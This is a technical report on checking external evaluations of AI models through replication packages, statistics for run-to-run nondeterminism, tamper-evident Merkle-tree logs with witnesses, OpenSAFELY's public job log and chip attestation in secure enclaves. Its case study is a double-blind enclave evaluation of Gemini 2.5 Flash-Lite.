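| Prompts and items | Full text, or a hash if confidential | Full text as it reached the model |
| Code and container | Full code and image | The same files, with matching hashes |
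| Answers, activations and classifiers | Hashes | The files |
| Scores of all 40 settings and verdict on each item | The scores if the reviewer approves them, otherwise hashes | The files |
| Instructions and mock model | Everything | A copy |

### Why identical code can give different outputs

A certifier with the complete package may still get different answers from the model. One reason is sampling, in which the software normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. The team can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token. It can also fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the draws, and that other differences arise in the arithmetic before them.

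Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In a language model the differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too.

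The order of addition changes mostly because of other users. A server processes requests in batches, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the batch's size. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

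Hardware also affects the output, because different chips group the sums differently. Cooper and colleagues ran three small open-weight models on three types of Nvidia processor at temperature 0. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the text differed between at least two of the processors for 31% to 100% of problems.

### How far the fixes go

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the work took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the extra time from about 62% to about 34%. It also describes LLM-42, which runs the model in the ordinary way, checks the output against a deterministic calculation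 and redoes any part that doesn't match.

Batch-invariant routines alone do not make different processors produce the same output. One remedy is to calculate with more digits, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that this offers no guarantee. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, a method of this kind reduced the share of problems whose output text differed between processors to at most 0.51%. They then fixed the order of addition in the model's linear layers, where most of the computation takes place, and the differences disappeared in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, one problem still differed because of a part of the model they hadn't rewritten. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and ran on one processor at a time. The largest closed models need many processors, so it isn't clear how well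 the method would work on them.

A restricted environment has an advantage here. A commercial service would lose money if every answer took a third longer, but a study with 2,000 items can tolerate the delay. The custodian can also reserve a machine for the study so no one else's requests enter the batch. According to *DiFR* (2025), a checker can re-run the model once and require identical output if the model, software and type of processor stay the same and the routines are batch-invariant. With zero tolerance, 1,799 would be a mismatch.

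### How often verdicts flip

If the custodian can't provide those conditions, the certifier needs to know how often a verdict changes by chance. Many changes in the text are harmless, as with Feynman's birthplace. The measured rates vary widely and come mostly from studies in which a language model judges other models' answers.

Ayyagari fixed the model versions, set the temperature to 0 and ran each judge ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was 4.9% on one benchmark and 5.3% on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on the first benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5–10%. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of several models on 294 questions and found that 5.37% of the results changed. The number of changes ranged from none for one model to 32 for another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), with 50 trials per question, found a mean flip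 rate of 14% and a maximum of 56%. So 5% is a realistic figure for the invented study, but the team would have to measure its own rate.

Verdicts that change between runs tend to be close calls. In the stability test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the model's average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 for every verdict that changed. If the hypothetical team stores the classifier's score for each item, a certifier can check whether the changed verdicts were borderline. A confident verdict that reverses suggests a real difference between the runs.

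Long tasks are noisier because an early difference can change all the later steps. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points.

### When a re-run counts as a match

Suppose the certifier re-runs the invented study on the same 2,000 items, and 5% of verdicts flip at random. Each verdict scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the difference for each item is the certifier's score minus the team's. This difference is 0 if the verdicts agree and +1 or −1 if they don't. If the two runs differ only by chance, flips in both directions are equally likely, so the average difference is 0 and the variance is the average squared difference. The squared difference is 1 for every flip and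 0 otherwise, so the variance equals the flip rate, 0.05.

If the items flip independently, their variances add up:

2,000 × 0.05 = 100

The standard deviation is √100 = 10 items, and 10 out of 2,000 is 0.5 percentage points.

Suppose the re-run gets 1,768 items correct, or 88.4%. That is 32 fewer than 1,800, a gap of 3.2 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap this large in about one re-run in 700, so the certifier should report a mismatch and look for a cause.

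Now suppose another team writes 2,000 new items, which makes the study a replication. Each team has drawn its own sample, and some samples are easier than others. With an accuracy of 90%, the variance of one team's score is 0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000 = 0.000045, a standard deviation of about 0.67 points. The samples are independent, so the variance of the difference between the scores is twice that:

√(2 × 0.000045) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

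The gap of 1.6 points is now only 1.7 standard deviations. Two honestly conducted studies of the same effect would differ by at least that much about 9% of the time, so 88.4% is compatible with 90%. The random flips don't need to be added separately, because the standard deviation of 0.95 points already includes every reason a verdict on a fresh item may be right or wrong.

These two cases are easy to confuse. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. Pooling all the runs as if each were a separate problem, a common shortcut, gave an interval about twice as wide as it should be for the same problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

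The flip rate also determines how strict a re-run is. If a result within two standard deviations counts as a match, the limits for the invented study are as follows.

| Verdicts that flip | Standard deviation | Counts that match 1,800 | Does 1,768 match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,800 only | No |
| 1% | 0.22 points | 1,792 to 1,808 | No |
| 5% | 0.50 points | 1,780 to 1,820 | No |
| 14% | 0.84 points | 1,767 to 1,833 | Yes |

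A noisier study is therefore easier to "reproduce", so it is worth publishing the flip rate next to the tolerance. At 90% accuracy, chance alone can flip at most 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of verdicts. At that rate, the standard deviation is 0.95 points, and re-running the old items is no stricter than testing on new ones.

The team has to run the final analysis more than once before leaving, to measure the flip rate. Zhou considers two or three runs enough to separate run-to-run noise from differences between problems, while Ayyagari recommends at least five. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* supports doing more than two, because with only two runs a server problem on one day looks the same as random flipping. A team with less than a week of access may have to settle for three runs, ideally on different days.

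A certifier should also compare the verdicts item by item, since equal totals can hide changes that cancel out. In Ding and colleagues' archive, 22 of the 23 contradicted verdicts involved leading versions of the agent, yet the totals of the top two didn't change. If 100 verdicts differ in the invented study and the total falls from 1,800 to 1,768, then 66 verdicts went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Random changes would split about evenly, so a lopsided split suggests that something changed between the runs, such as a library, a filter or the date in a prompt.

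## Keeping and reading tamper-evident logs

A replication package contains only what the team chose to include. If a team tried 400 settings and packaged 40, a certifier could re-run all 40 without learning about the other 360. To find out about them, the certifier needs a record that the team didn't write and that nobody could have edited without detection. A tamper-evident log is a record of actions built so that other people can detect if anyone later deletes or alters entries.

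Many restricted environments already keep some records. *Multiple modes of data sharing can facilitate secondary use* (Tamuhla, Lulamba and colleagues, 2023) describes environments for health data that log users' queries to hold them accountable. A custodian can use such logs to look for misuse, but checking a scientific finding requires more detailed logs that people outside the custodian can read.

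### What to record

A useful log has one entry for each job (one run of a program inside the environment). The table shows an example from the invented study.

| Field | Example entry | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Project 12, researcher B | Whether the person belonged to the approved team |
| When | 3 March, 14:05 to 14:09 | Whether the run came after the team published its plan |
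| Snapshot | Hash of the weights and serving software | Whether all runs used the same model |
| Code | Hash of the program and container image | Whether the archived program matches the logged one |
| Query | Setting 17, hash of the file of 2,000 items | How many settings the team tried, and whether the items changed |
| Output | Hash of the result file | Whether the published table matches a logged result |
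| Export decision | None requested | How many results stayed inside, and whether the custodian blocked any |

The last row lets readers check the custodian as well as the team. If a developer approves every favourable table and refuses the unfavourable ones, readers can see a run of refusals even though they can't see the refused tables.

Leaving a field out of a log limits what a certifier can do later. *FAIR by design (TRACE)* (Müller, Geisler and colleagues, 2026) describes a research environment at a Munich university hospital that logs each extraction of data with a time and a user identifier. It also stores each version of a dataset with the scripts that analysed it, but it doesn't capture the computing environment, so a certifier could recover the data and the code but would have to guess the library versions.

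The custodian also has to log every program that runs in the environment, not only calls to the model. In the invented study, the model answers 2,000 questions once, and the software stores the activations. The team then trains its classifiers on the stored file without using the model again, so a log of model calls would look the same whether the team trained one classifier or 400.

### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

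Numbering the entries offers some protection against deletion, because a missing number is easy to notice. But whoever runs the log can delete an entry and renumber the ones after it.

A hash chain makes it harder to change a log unnoticed. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so any change to entry 17 changes its hash, and entry 18 no longer matches. To hide the change, the operator has to recompute every later entry, which a computer can do quickly. The chain therefore helps only if someone outside has kept a copy of the latest hash. If a journal records that hash on the day the team leaves, it can later tell whether anyone has rewritten the entries up to that point. Datta, Chua and Gu (2023), in *GOVERNR*, mention an early version of this idea, printing the hash in a newspaper advertisement.

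Long hash chains are inconvenient to check. To show that the first of a million entries is still in the chain, the operator has to supply a hash for each of the 999,999 later entries, which is about 32 megabytes at 32 bytes per hash. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in a branching structure, which reduces this to a few hundred bytes.

The best-known use of Merkle trees for public logs is Certificate Transparency. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certification authority. If an authority issues one to the wrong person, that person can pose as the site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for any they didn't request. This helps them catch wrong certificates but doesn't stop authorities from issuing them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the system only for websites but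 notes that the mechanism would work for any kind of data.

Suppose the log has seven entries. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. Entry 7 has no partner, so its hash joins the tree one level up.

```
                 root
               /      \
           1–4          5–7
          /    \       /    \
       1–2    3–4    5–6     7
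       / \    / \    / \
      1   2  3   4  5   6
```

Before hashing, the software adds one marker to entries and a different one to pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose entry 4 is the team's best run, and a reader has the entry and the published root. The operator supplies the hashes of entry 3, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–7. The reader hashes entry 4 and combines the result with the hash of entry 3 to get the hash of 3–4, then with the hash of 1–2 to get that of 1–4, and finally with the hash of 5–7. If the final hash equals the published root, entry 4 is in the log. The reader sees only hashes of the other six entries, which may belong to other research teams.

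The proof needs at most one hash per level, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so with a million entries the proof takes up about

20 × 32 = 640 bytes

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log since an earlier date. Suppose a journal saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has seven. The operator supplies the hashes for 1–4, 5–6 and 7. The journal combines 1–4 with 5–6, which should give the old root. It then combines 5–6 with 7 to get 5–7, and combines 1–4 with 5–7, which should give the new root. If the operator has altered entry 2 since then, the new log has a different hash for 1–4, and no single hash for 1–4 can produce both roots. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit on the proof's length, which for a million entries is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

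### Two versions of the same log

An operator can pass all of these tests and still cheat by keeping two logs. If another team's study embarrassed the developer in the invented case, the developer could show that team a log with its entries and show a regulator a log without them. Both would receive valid proofs, because each proof refers only to the root that the reader has. They would discover this only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, known as a split view, and leave the remedy outside their specification.

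The usual remedy is to have witnesses, independent organisations that make the comparison on everyone's behalf. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* describes their job as checking that logs only grow and that all users get the same view. Each witness stores the last root it saw from a log. When the operator publishes a new root, it sends the witness a consistency proof. If the new log extends the old one, the witness signs the new root. Under *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification for these signatures, readers look for signatures from enough witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

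The number of witness signatures that readers require affects whether an operator can get conflicting roots signed. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, two conflicting roots would need six signatures in total. At least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers required only two signatures, the operator could show one log to two witnesses and another log to two others, and all four could sign in good faith.

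An operator might also hide recent entries by giving a reader an old root. Filippo Valsorda, a software engineer, encountered this problem while adding a log to a service that looks up people's encryption keys. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, he suggests checking the date on the witnesses' signatures.

Witnesses receive only hashes, so a custodian can use them without revealing anything about the model or the studies. A university, a journal and a government institute could all act as witnesses for an AI company's log. Building a log needn't take much work. Valsorda's first working version of the log took about 250 lines of code on top of existing tools.

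### A public log of research on English health records

OpenSAFELY is a restricted environment for analysing patient records from England's family doctors. A team at Oxford's Bennett Institute built it during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it now covers more than 99% of the population. Researchers never see the records. They write their code on dummy data with the same structure, send the code to a secure data centre, and view the resulting tables and graphs there. According to OpenSAFELY, at least two trained people then check any result a researcher wants to take out.

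Researchers can run code on the real records only through OpenSAFELY's job system, which logs each request publicly. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenSAFELY* that this produces a public log of every line of code ever run on the data. Since 2023, readers have also been able to view the log by researcher, project or organisation (OpenSAFELY, *User, project, and organisation Event Logs added*, 2023).

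OpenSAFELY's *Event log* keeps failed requests on its list. Of 25 requests from 4 to 12 September 2025, 13 had succeeded, 11 had failed and one was still running. Each entry includes the researcher, project, organisation, start time and number of jobs. On 9 September, a University of Bristol project on illness after COVID-19 submitted a request with 904 jobs, which failed after one job. Three days later, a request with 896 jobs from the same project was nearly finished. Counting each request as one attempt would therefore give a total that is off by a factor of several hundred.

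Each request has a page with more detail. OpenSAFELY's *Job request* page for number 24396 lists the researcher, the exact version of the code (identified by a hash), the part of the code that ran, and the running time of 32 minutes and 47 seconds. It also links to a comparison with other versions of the code.

The log shows that a job ran, but not what the researcher found or why they didn't publish it. Readers can also easily misread "failed", which means that the program didn't finish, not that the researchers found no effect. One OpenSAFELY request failed because its list of medical codes was out of date. A team may keep its analysis code private while working on it, but must publish it with the results, and no later than 12 months after running it on real data.

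The log doesn't include work on dummy data, but these attempts don't need to be counted. OpenSAFELY generates the dummy data independently of the real records, so a researcher who tries 100 analyses on it learns nothing about which will give the best result on the real records. Attempts on the mock model in the invented study's package don't need to be counted either if the model returns random numbers.

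Nab and colleagues found 59 completed papers from 11 organisations by January 2024, and all 59 had published their code. In medical research generally, the code-sharing rate is below 0.5%. OpenSAFELY reports that more than 25 organisations had published research using its platform by June 2026. Nab and colleagues also argue that the log discourages data dredging, where researchers search a dataset until they find something to report. This is plausible, but they did not measure dredging.

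OpenSAFELY's detailed description of its log mentions neither a hash chain nor witnesses. Requests are numbered in sequence, and the ten most recent on its front page in June 2026 ran from 26282 to 26291 without a gap, but readers still have to trust the operator not to remove entries. Relying on that trust may be acceptable for a publicly funded university service. An AI company that logs studies of its own product has a stronger motive to remove an entry, so there is a good case for using a hash chain and witnesses from the start.

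### Counting attempts

Counting attempts is probably the most valuable scientific use of a log. Suppose each of the team's 40 classifiers has a true accuracy of 88.5%, and their errors are independent. On 2,000 items, each would be right on 1,770 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(2,000 × 0.885 × 0.115) ≈ 14.3 items

A single such classifier would reach 1,800 only about 2% of the time. But the best of 40 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.1 to 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, or about 30 items here. So the team should expect its best classifier to score around 1,800, or 90%, even though none of the 40 has a true accuracy above 88.5%.

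The size of the test makes a big difference.

| Settings tried | Expected best score on 2,000 items | Expected best score on 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 91.9% |
| 40 | 90.0% | 93.1% |
| 100 | 90.3% | 93.8% |

Trying 100 settings instead of 40 raises the best score by only 0.3 points on the large test, but cutting the test to 200 items raises it by about three points at 40 settings. A reader therefore needs to know both the number of settings tried and the number of test items to judge a best score.

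A re-run can't detect this kind of inflation. If the computation is deterministic, the winning classifier gets the same 1,800 items right again, because it is lucky on those particular items. If 5% of verdicts flip at random, about a quarter of the luck comes from the flips and disappears on the second run. The expected score is then about 1,793, well within the 1,780 to 1,820 range that counts as a match at that flip rate.

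Even a replication may not show that the reported 90% accuracy is inflated. On 2,000 new items, the classifier would get about 1,770 right, or 88.5%, which is 1.5 points lower. The difference between two honest studies of this size has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, so most readers would call a gap of 1.6 standard deviations compatible with chance. But someone who knows from the log that the team tried 40 settings can work out that 90% is the expected best score among 40 classifiers with a true accuracy of 88.5%.

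The inflation is smaller when the settings tend to make mistakes on the same items. A correlation of 0.75 between their errors would halve the inflation, to about 0.8 points. The certifier can measure this correlation if the custodian has kept each setting's verdict on each item.

The number of log entries can differ from the number of attempts. Suppose the invented team's log has 130 scoring jobs. If 10 crashed and the other 120 are three repeats of each of 40 settings, the team made 40 attempts and repeated them to measure the flip rate. But a single job might contain a loop that trains all 40 classifiers. To count the attempts, a certifier has to read the code and compare the settings with those in the registered plan.

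The certifier should also check the item files closely, because changing the labelling rule in the invented study moved the score from 90% to 78%, far more than luck could. If the log contains three different hashes for the item file, the certifier should ask what was in the two files the team didn't use. The explanation may be innocent, such as a spelling correction. The order of entries matters too. If the team says it chose its setting on one set of items and tested it on another, the second file should first appear in the log after the choice.

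### What a log can miss

A log covers only the machines connected to it. The team in the invented study may have tuned its questions through the developer's public API before the visit, and the developer can run the weights on its own computers at any time. OpenSAFELY avoids most of this problem by making the job system the only way for researchers to run code on the real records. An AI company can impose the same rule on visitors, but it can't easily prove it follows the rule itself. Readers should therefore be cautious about a company's claim that it tested a behaviour once and found nothing, even if outside researchers' work on the same model is fully logged.

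A log can also preserve a false entry. If the software logs the hash of one snapshot while the machine is running another, every inclusion and consistency proof will still pass. Witnesses won't detect the mismatch, because they don't check whether entries are true. Linking an entry to the software that actually ran requires hardware attestation.

Someone has to read the log. Valsorda compares a log that nobody monitors to a backup that nobody has tried to restore. In Certificate Transparency, website owners have an obvious reason to look for certificates in their own name. The incentives to monitor a research log are weaker. Researchers can check that their own entries are there, but they have no reason to draw attention to their 39 unpublished results. A journal could address this by requiring authors to submit the root and their entry numbers, and by asking a certifier to count the attempts.

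Public access alone doesn't guarantee this kind of reading. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY blog posts* describe a project in which an intern analysed 301 code files from 65 OpenSAFELY repositories to find out which features of its query language researchers use. Openness made this useful work possible, but the intern used the published code rather than the log and wasn't checking anyone's findings.

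### Keeping the researchers' tests confidential

A detailed log reveals the researchers' work to its custodian. If the developer in the invented study can read the 2,000 questions, it can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. That model might then do well on those questions without being more honest, and the team would have to write a new set.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that protecting evaluators matters as much as protecting the model's owner. They say a privacy problem exists when one side needs information that the other wants to keep secret, and that the problem is mutual when this is true in both directions. Here, the team needs access to the model's internals, and the developer needs to know that the team is staying within the agreed limits.

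Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software detected official tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the car's emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need to rely on such signs, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. When evaluators use a developer's API, the developer can in principle observe everything they do. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but it isn't clear that evaluators can verify this. Because of this risk, the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set away from the API.

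The simplest protection is to put hashes in the public log and keep the text elsewhere. Someone counting attempts needs the time, the snapshot and the hashes of the code and items, but not the questions. As in the replication package, each file needs a random string added before hashing. A plain hash won't hide researchers' names either, because names are easy to guess. Valsorda hashed email addresses with a function that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but that anyone can check with a proof from the holder. He also saves the original text before adding its hash to the log, because outsiders can't tell whether an operator has lost the original or is refusing to show it.

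The custodian can also delay releasing the full text. OpenSAFELY's 12-month limit works for code, which a team rarely needs to keep secret after publishing its paper. It works less well for test questions that the team wants to use on the next three models. Their release date could depend on the last planned use, with a certifier allowed to read them earlier.

If a research team has broken up, a third party can help auditors get access to its data. Datta and colleagues built a tool that encrypts research data in the researcher's browser and sends only hashes to an outside timestamping service. The researcher can split the key between the organisation that stores the data and an ombudsman. Neither can read the data alone, but together they can decrypt it for an audit, even without the researcher.

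These methods hide the questions from the public, and Datta and colleagues' system also hides them from the staff who store them. A developer that runs the study on its own machines can still see the questions, because the model has to read them as ordinary text. Bucknall and colleagues suggest two ways around this. A neutral intermediary could run the evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. The other option is to use secure enclaves, though an early demonstration was limited to benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

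It is reasonable to object that this much secrecy prevents outsiders from judging a test's quality and may prevent the developer from helping to improve it. Anthropic said after one outside evaluation that it could have helped the evaluators more if it had known the details of their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept both objections, but reply that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, that less sensitive tests could be more open, and that developers could provide much of the same help by giving evaluators more access and information.

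The developer also has good reason to check that a visitor's program isn't copying the weights. It can do that by reading the program but not the questions, as in the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite pilot. The invented team could work the same way. The developer would approve the code that records activations, the 2,000 questions would stay encrypted until they reached the enclave, and the public log would contain a hash of each file.

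## Proving which model and code produced a result

In the invented study, the log could list the agreed snapshot while the machine runs another version, and the team would still get plausible answers and activations. Attestation makes such a swap easier to detect because the evidence of what ran comes from the chip, not from software the custodian controls.

### How a chip signs for its software

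*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for secure enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. The manufacturer first burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so a verifier can tell a genuine chip's signature from one faked on an ordinary computer.

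When the enclave starts, each layer of its software hashes the next one before handing over control. The firmware hashes the core of the operating system, the operating system hashes the software that runs containers, and so on up to the team's own program. Because each layer is hashed before it runs, an altered layer can't hide its own alteration. The chip signs these hashes, called measurements, in an attestation report.

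A measurement is not useful unless someone knows which software produces it. Reproducible builds solve this problem by ensuring that everyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same measurement. Most users won't compile it, but if the operator is running something other than the published source, one honest person who compiles it and publishes the mismatch is enough to expose the substitution.

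The verifier also has to rule out an old report. A developer could run the approved software on Monday, save the report, and present it on Friday while running something else. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce (a random number used once) and accepts only a report that contains it.

The verifier then checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that every measurement matches the expected value. It sends data only after these checks pass. At start-up, the enclave creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in the report. Another machine that passes on the genuine report can't read data encrypted with that key.

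The verifier still has to trust the lowest layers, because the processor's microcode and security firmware are closed-source and nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. The verifier can at least reject outdated versions, and since all customers get the same firmware, an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim.

Software above those layers can also undo the guarantee. If an enclave accepts remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the report, so Trask and colleagues require an operating system with remote login, keyboard and screen switched off. Attestation covers only what the enclave has measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that WhatsApp's AI service loaded some settings after the measurement, so the signed report didn't cover them. Researchers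 have also found weaknesses in enclave hardware, so a valid report is strong evidence but not certainty.

### What the signed report leaves open

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes attestation for public agencies that use language models to help assess grant applications. The agency would keep its model and scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them, but an appeals board could check that the agency used the approved versions. Bicakci stresses that this would not show that a score was fair. A poor model would also pass every check if the agency used it consistently.

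The same limits apply to the invented study.

| What a peer wants to know | Does attestation show it? | What else the peer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the approved program run on a genuine chip? | Yes, if the peer can link the measurements to source code | Reproducible builds |
| Did it load the agreed weights? | Only if the signed record includes their hash | A hash published before the study |
| Do customers use the same weights? | No | Evidence from the deployed service |
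| Do the 2,000 items test deception? | No | A review of the items, and new items that test other explanations |
| Is the analysis sound? | No | A review of the code and a count of the settings |

Model weights often reach the enclave as data after it has started. A report signed at start-up can't cover weights that arrive later, so the measured program has to hash them as it loads them and put the hash in a signed record. In TikTok's example for its ManaTEE system, the attestation report includes hashes of the AI model and the script that tested it.

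That hash is useful only if a peer has something to compare it with. Bicakci suggests that the agency sign a list of approved hashes for the model, scoring guide, prompt template and software, and publish it in a transparency log before any evaluation, so that the agency can't redefine the "correct" model afterwards. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list, because otherwise the organisation under scrutiny decides what counts as correct.

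If the developer in the invented study publishes the weights' hash on 1 March and the team's signed record of 3 March contains the same hash, the developer can't have swapped the file in between. But it could have prepared an unusually honest model in February and published that model's hash. To rule this out, the developer could serve its customers from enclaves that report the same hash. If it served them from ordinary computers, it could only state that the hashes match. According to Bicakci, Microsoft already runs a language-model service in enclaves, with a public list of the approved model, software and system prompt versions.

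A hash that doesn't match the deployed model's isn't proof of cheating. The hash will differ if the developer stores the weights at lower precision, or saves the same numbers in another file format. The developer should therefore publish a hash for each version it deploys and explain how the versions are related.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The most advanced public test of this approach involved a closed Google model and questions that Google couldn't see. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Trask and colleagues give the technical details. Evaluators had previously relied on contracts and on promises not to log their prompts, and the partners wanted a technical safeguard as well.

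| Organisation | Part in the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Google | Owned the model, and its cloud service hosted the enclave |
| AVERI | Ran the first evaluation and judged the model's answers |
| MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks | Supplied the prompts for AVERI's evaluation |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Ran the second evaluation, with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context |
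| OpenMined | Made PySyft, the software through which the parties submitted, approved and ran code |

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. For this evaluation, MLCommons took the prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed, so no developer could have seen them through its API. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

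The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues describe seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers its prompts and test code, and they agree to go ahead.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off.
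3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its code and its confidential files.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they have chosen.

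Step 6 is difficult when the code itself is secret. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each party black out parts of its code while the software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't copy the prompts to Google, even without being able to read it.

The Gemini evaluation fell short of this design. Google's code for running the model uses proprietary components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. The parties therefore couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the list. The partners told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

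Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of the operating system inside the enclave, and outsiders have validated its build process. But they can't compile an identical file from the source because each build uses private signing keys.

The most serious limit is that Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat. Here the cloud provider, Google, also owned the model and checked the evidence, so in principle it could have approved a false report without help from Intel or Nvidia. There is no sign that it did, but AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing. A separate verification service run by Intel was an alternative. NCC Group's *Public Report* on a security assessment that Google commissioned in 2025 describes a connection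 between that service and the same enclave product.

Trask and colleagues don't mention a published hash of Gemini's weights, so Google's assurance is also the main evidence that the enclave ran the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that customers use. The attestation doesn't cover the grading, because AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them.

The paper describes the set-up but gives no benchmark score or number of prompts, so readers learn nothing about how safe the model is. Its claim that the enclave slows computation by less than 5% comes from a 2023 Nvidia post, not from a measurement during the evaluation. The paper's authors all work for the participating organisations, and OpenMined thanks Google, among others, for early funding and support. The evaluation is good evidence that a developer and an evaluator can agree to work this way, but weaker evidence that an outsider could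 catch either of them cheating.

### What the other enclave tests add

The 2024 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's institute used no secret model or data. It ran GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, on five rows of a biology dataset in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that verified the enclave. Neither company owned the model or the data, so the verification was more independent than in the Gemini evaluation two years later.

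OpenMined recorded that the pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computer took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the model and deliver the results. People spent the other 27 minutes or so writing and approving the computation, even though they were all on the same call. Trask and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck in 2026.

The invented team needs to read activations, which neither project did. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested this in 2026 with Tinfoil, which sells enclave services. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's website, describes the test. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 processors and recorded its activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's institute.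 The enclave's protection added 33–38% to the running time, compared with the 5–7% that McCann-Sayles and Verma consider normal.

The overhead comes from the connection between the main processor and the graphics processor, which the enclave encrypts. Normally, the software records the hundreds of operations needed to produce a token and replays them with a single instruction. vllm-lens has to copy out the activations as each layer runs, and a replay would skip that copying, so the software sends each operation separately over the encrypted connection.

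| How the model ran | Without protection | With protection | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded operations, no activations | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| One operation at a time, no activations | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One operation at a time, with activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

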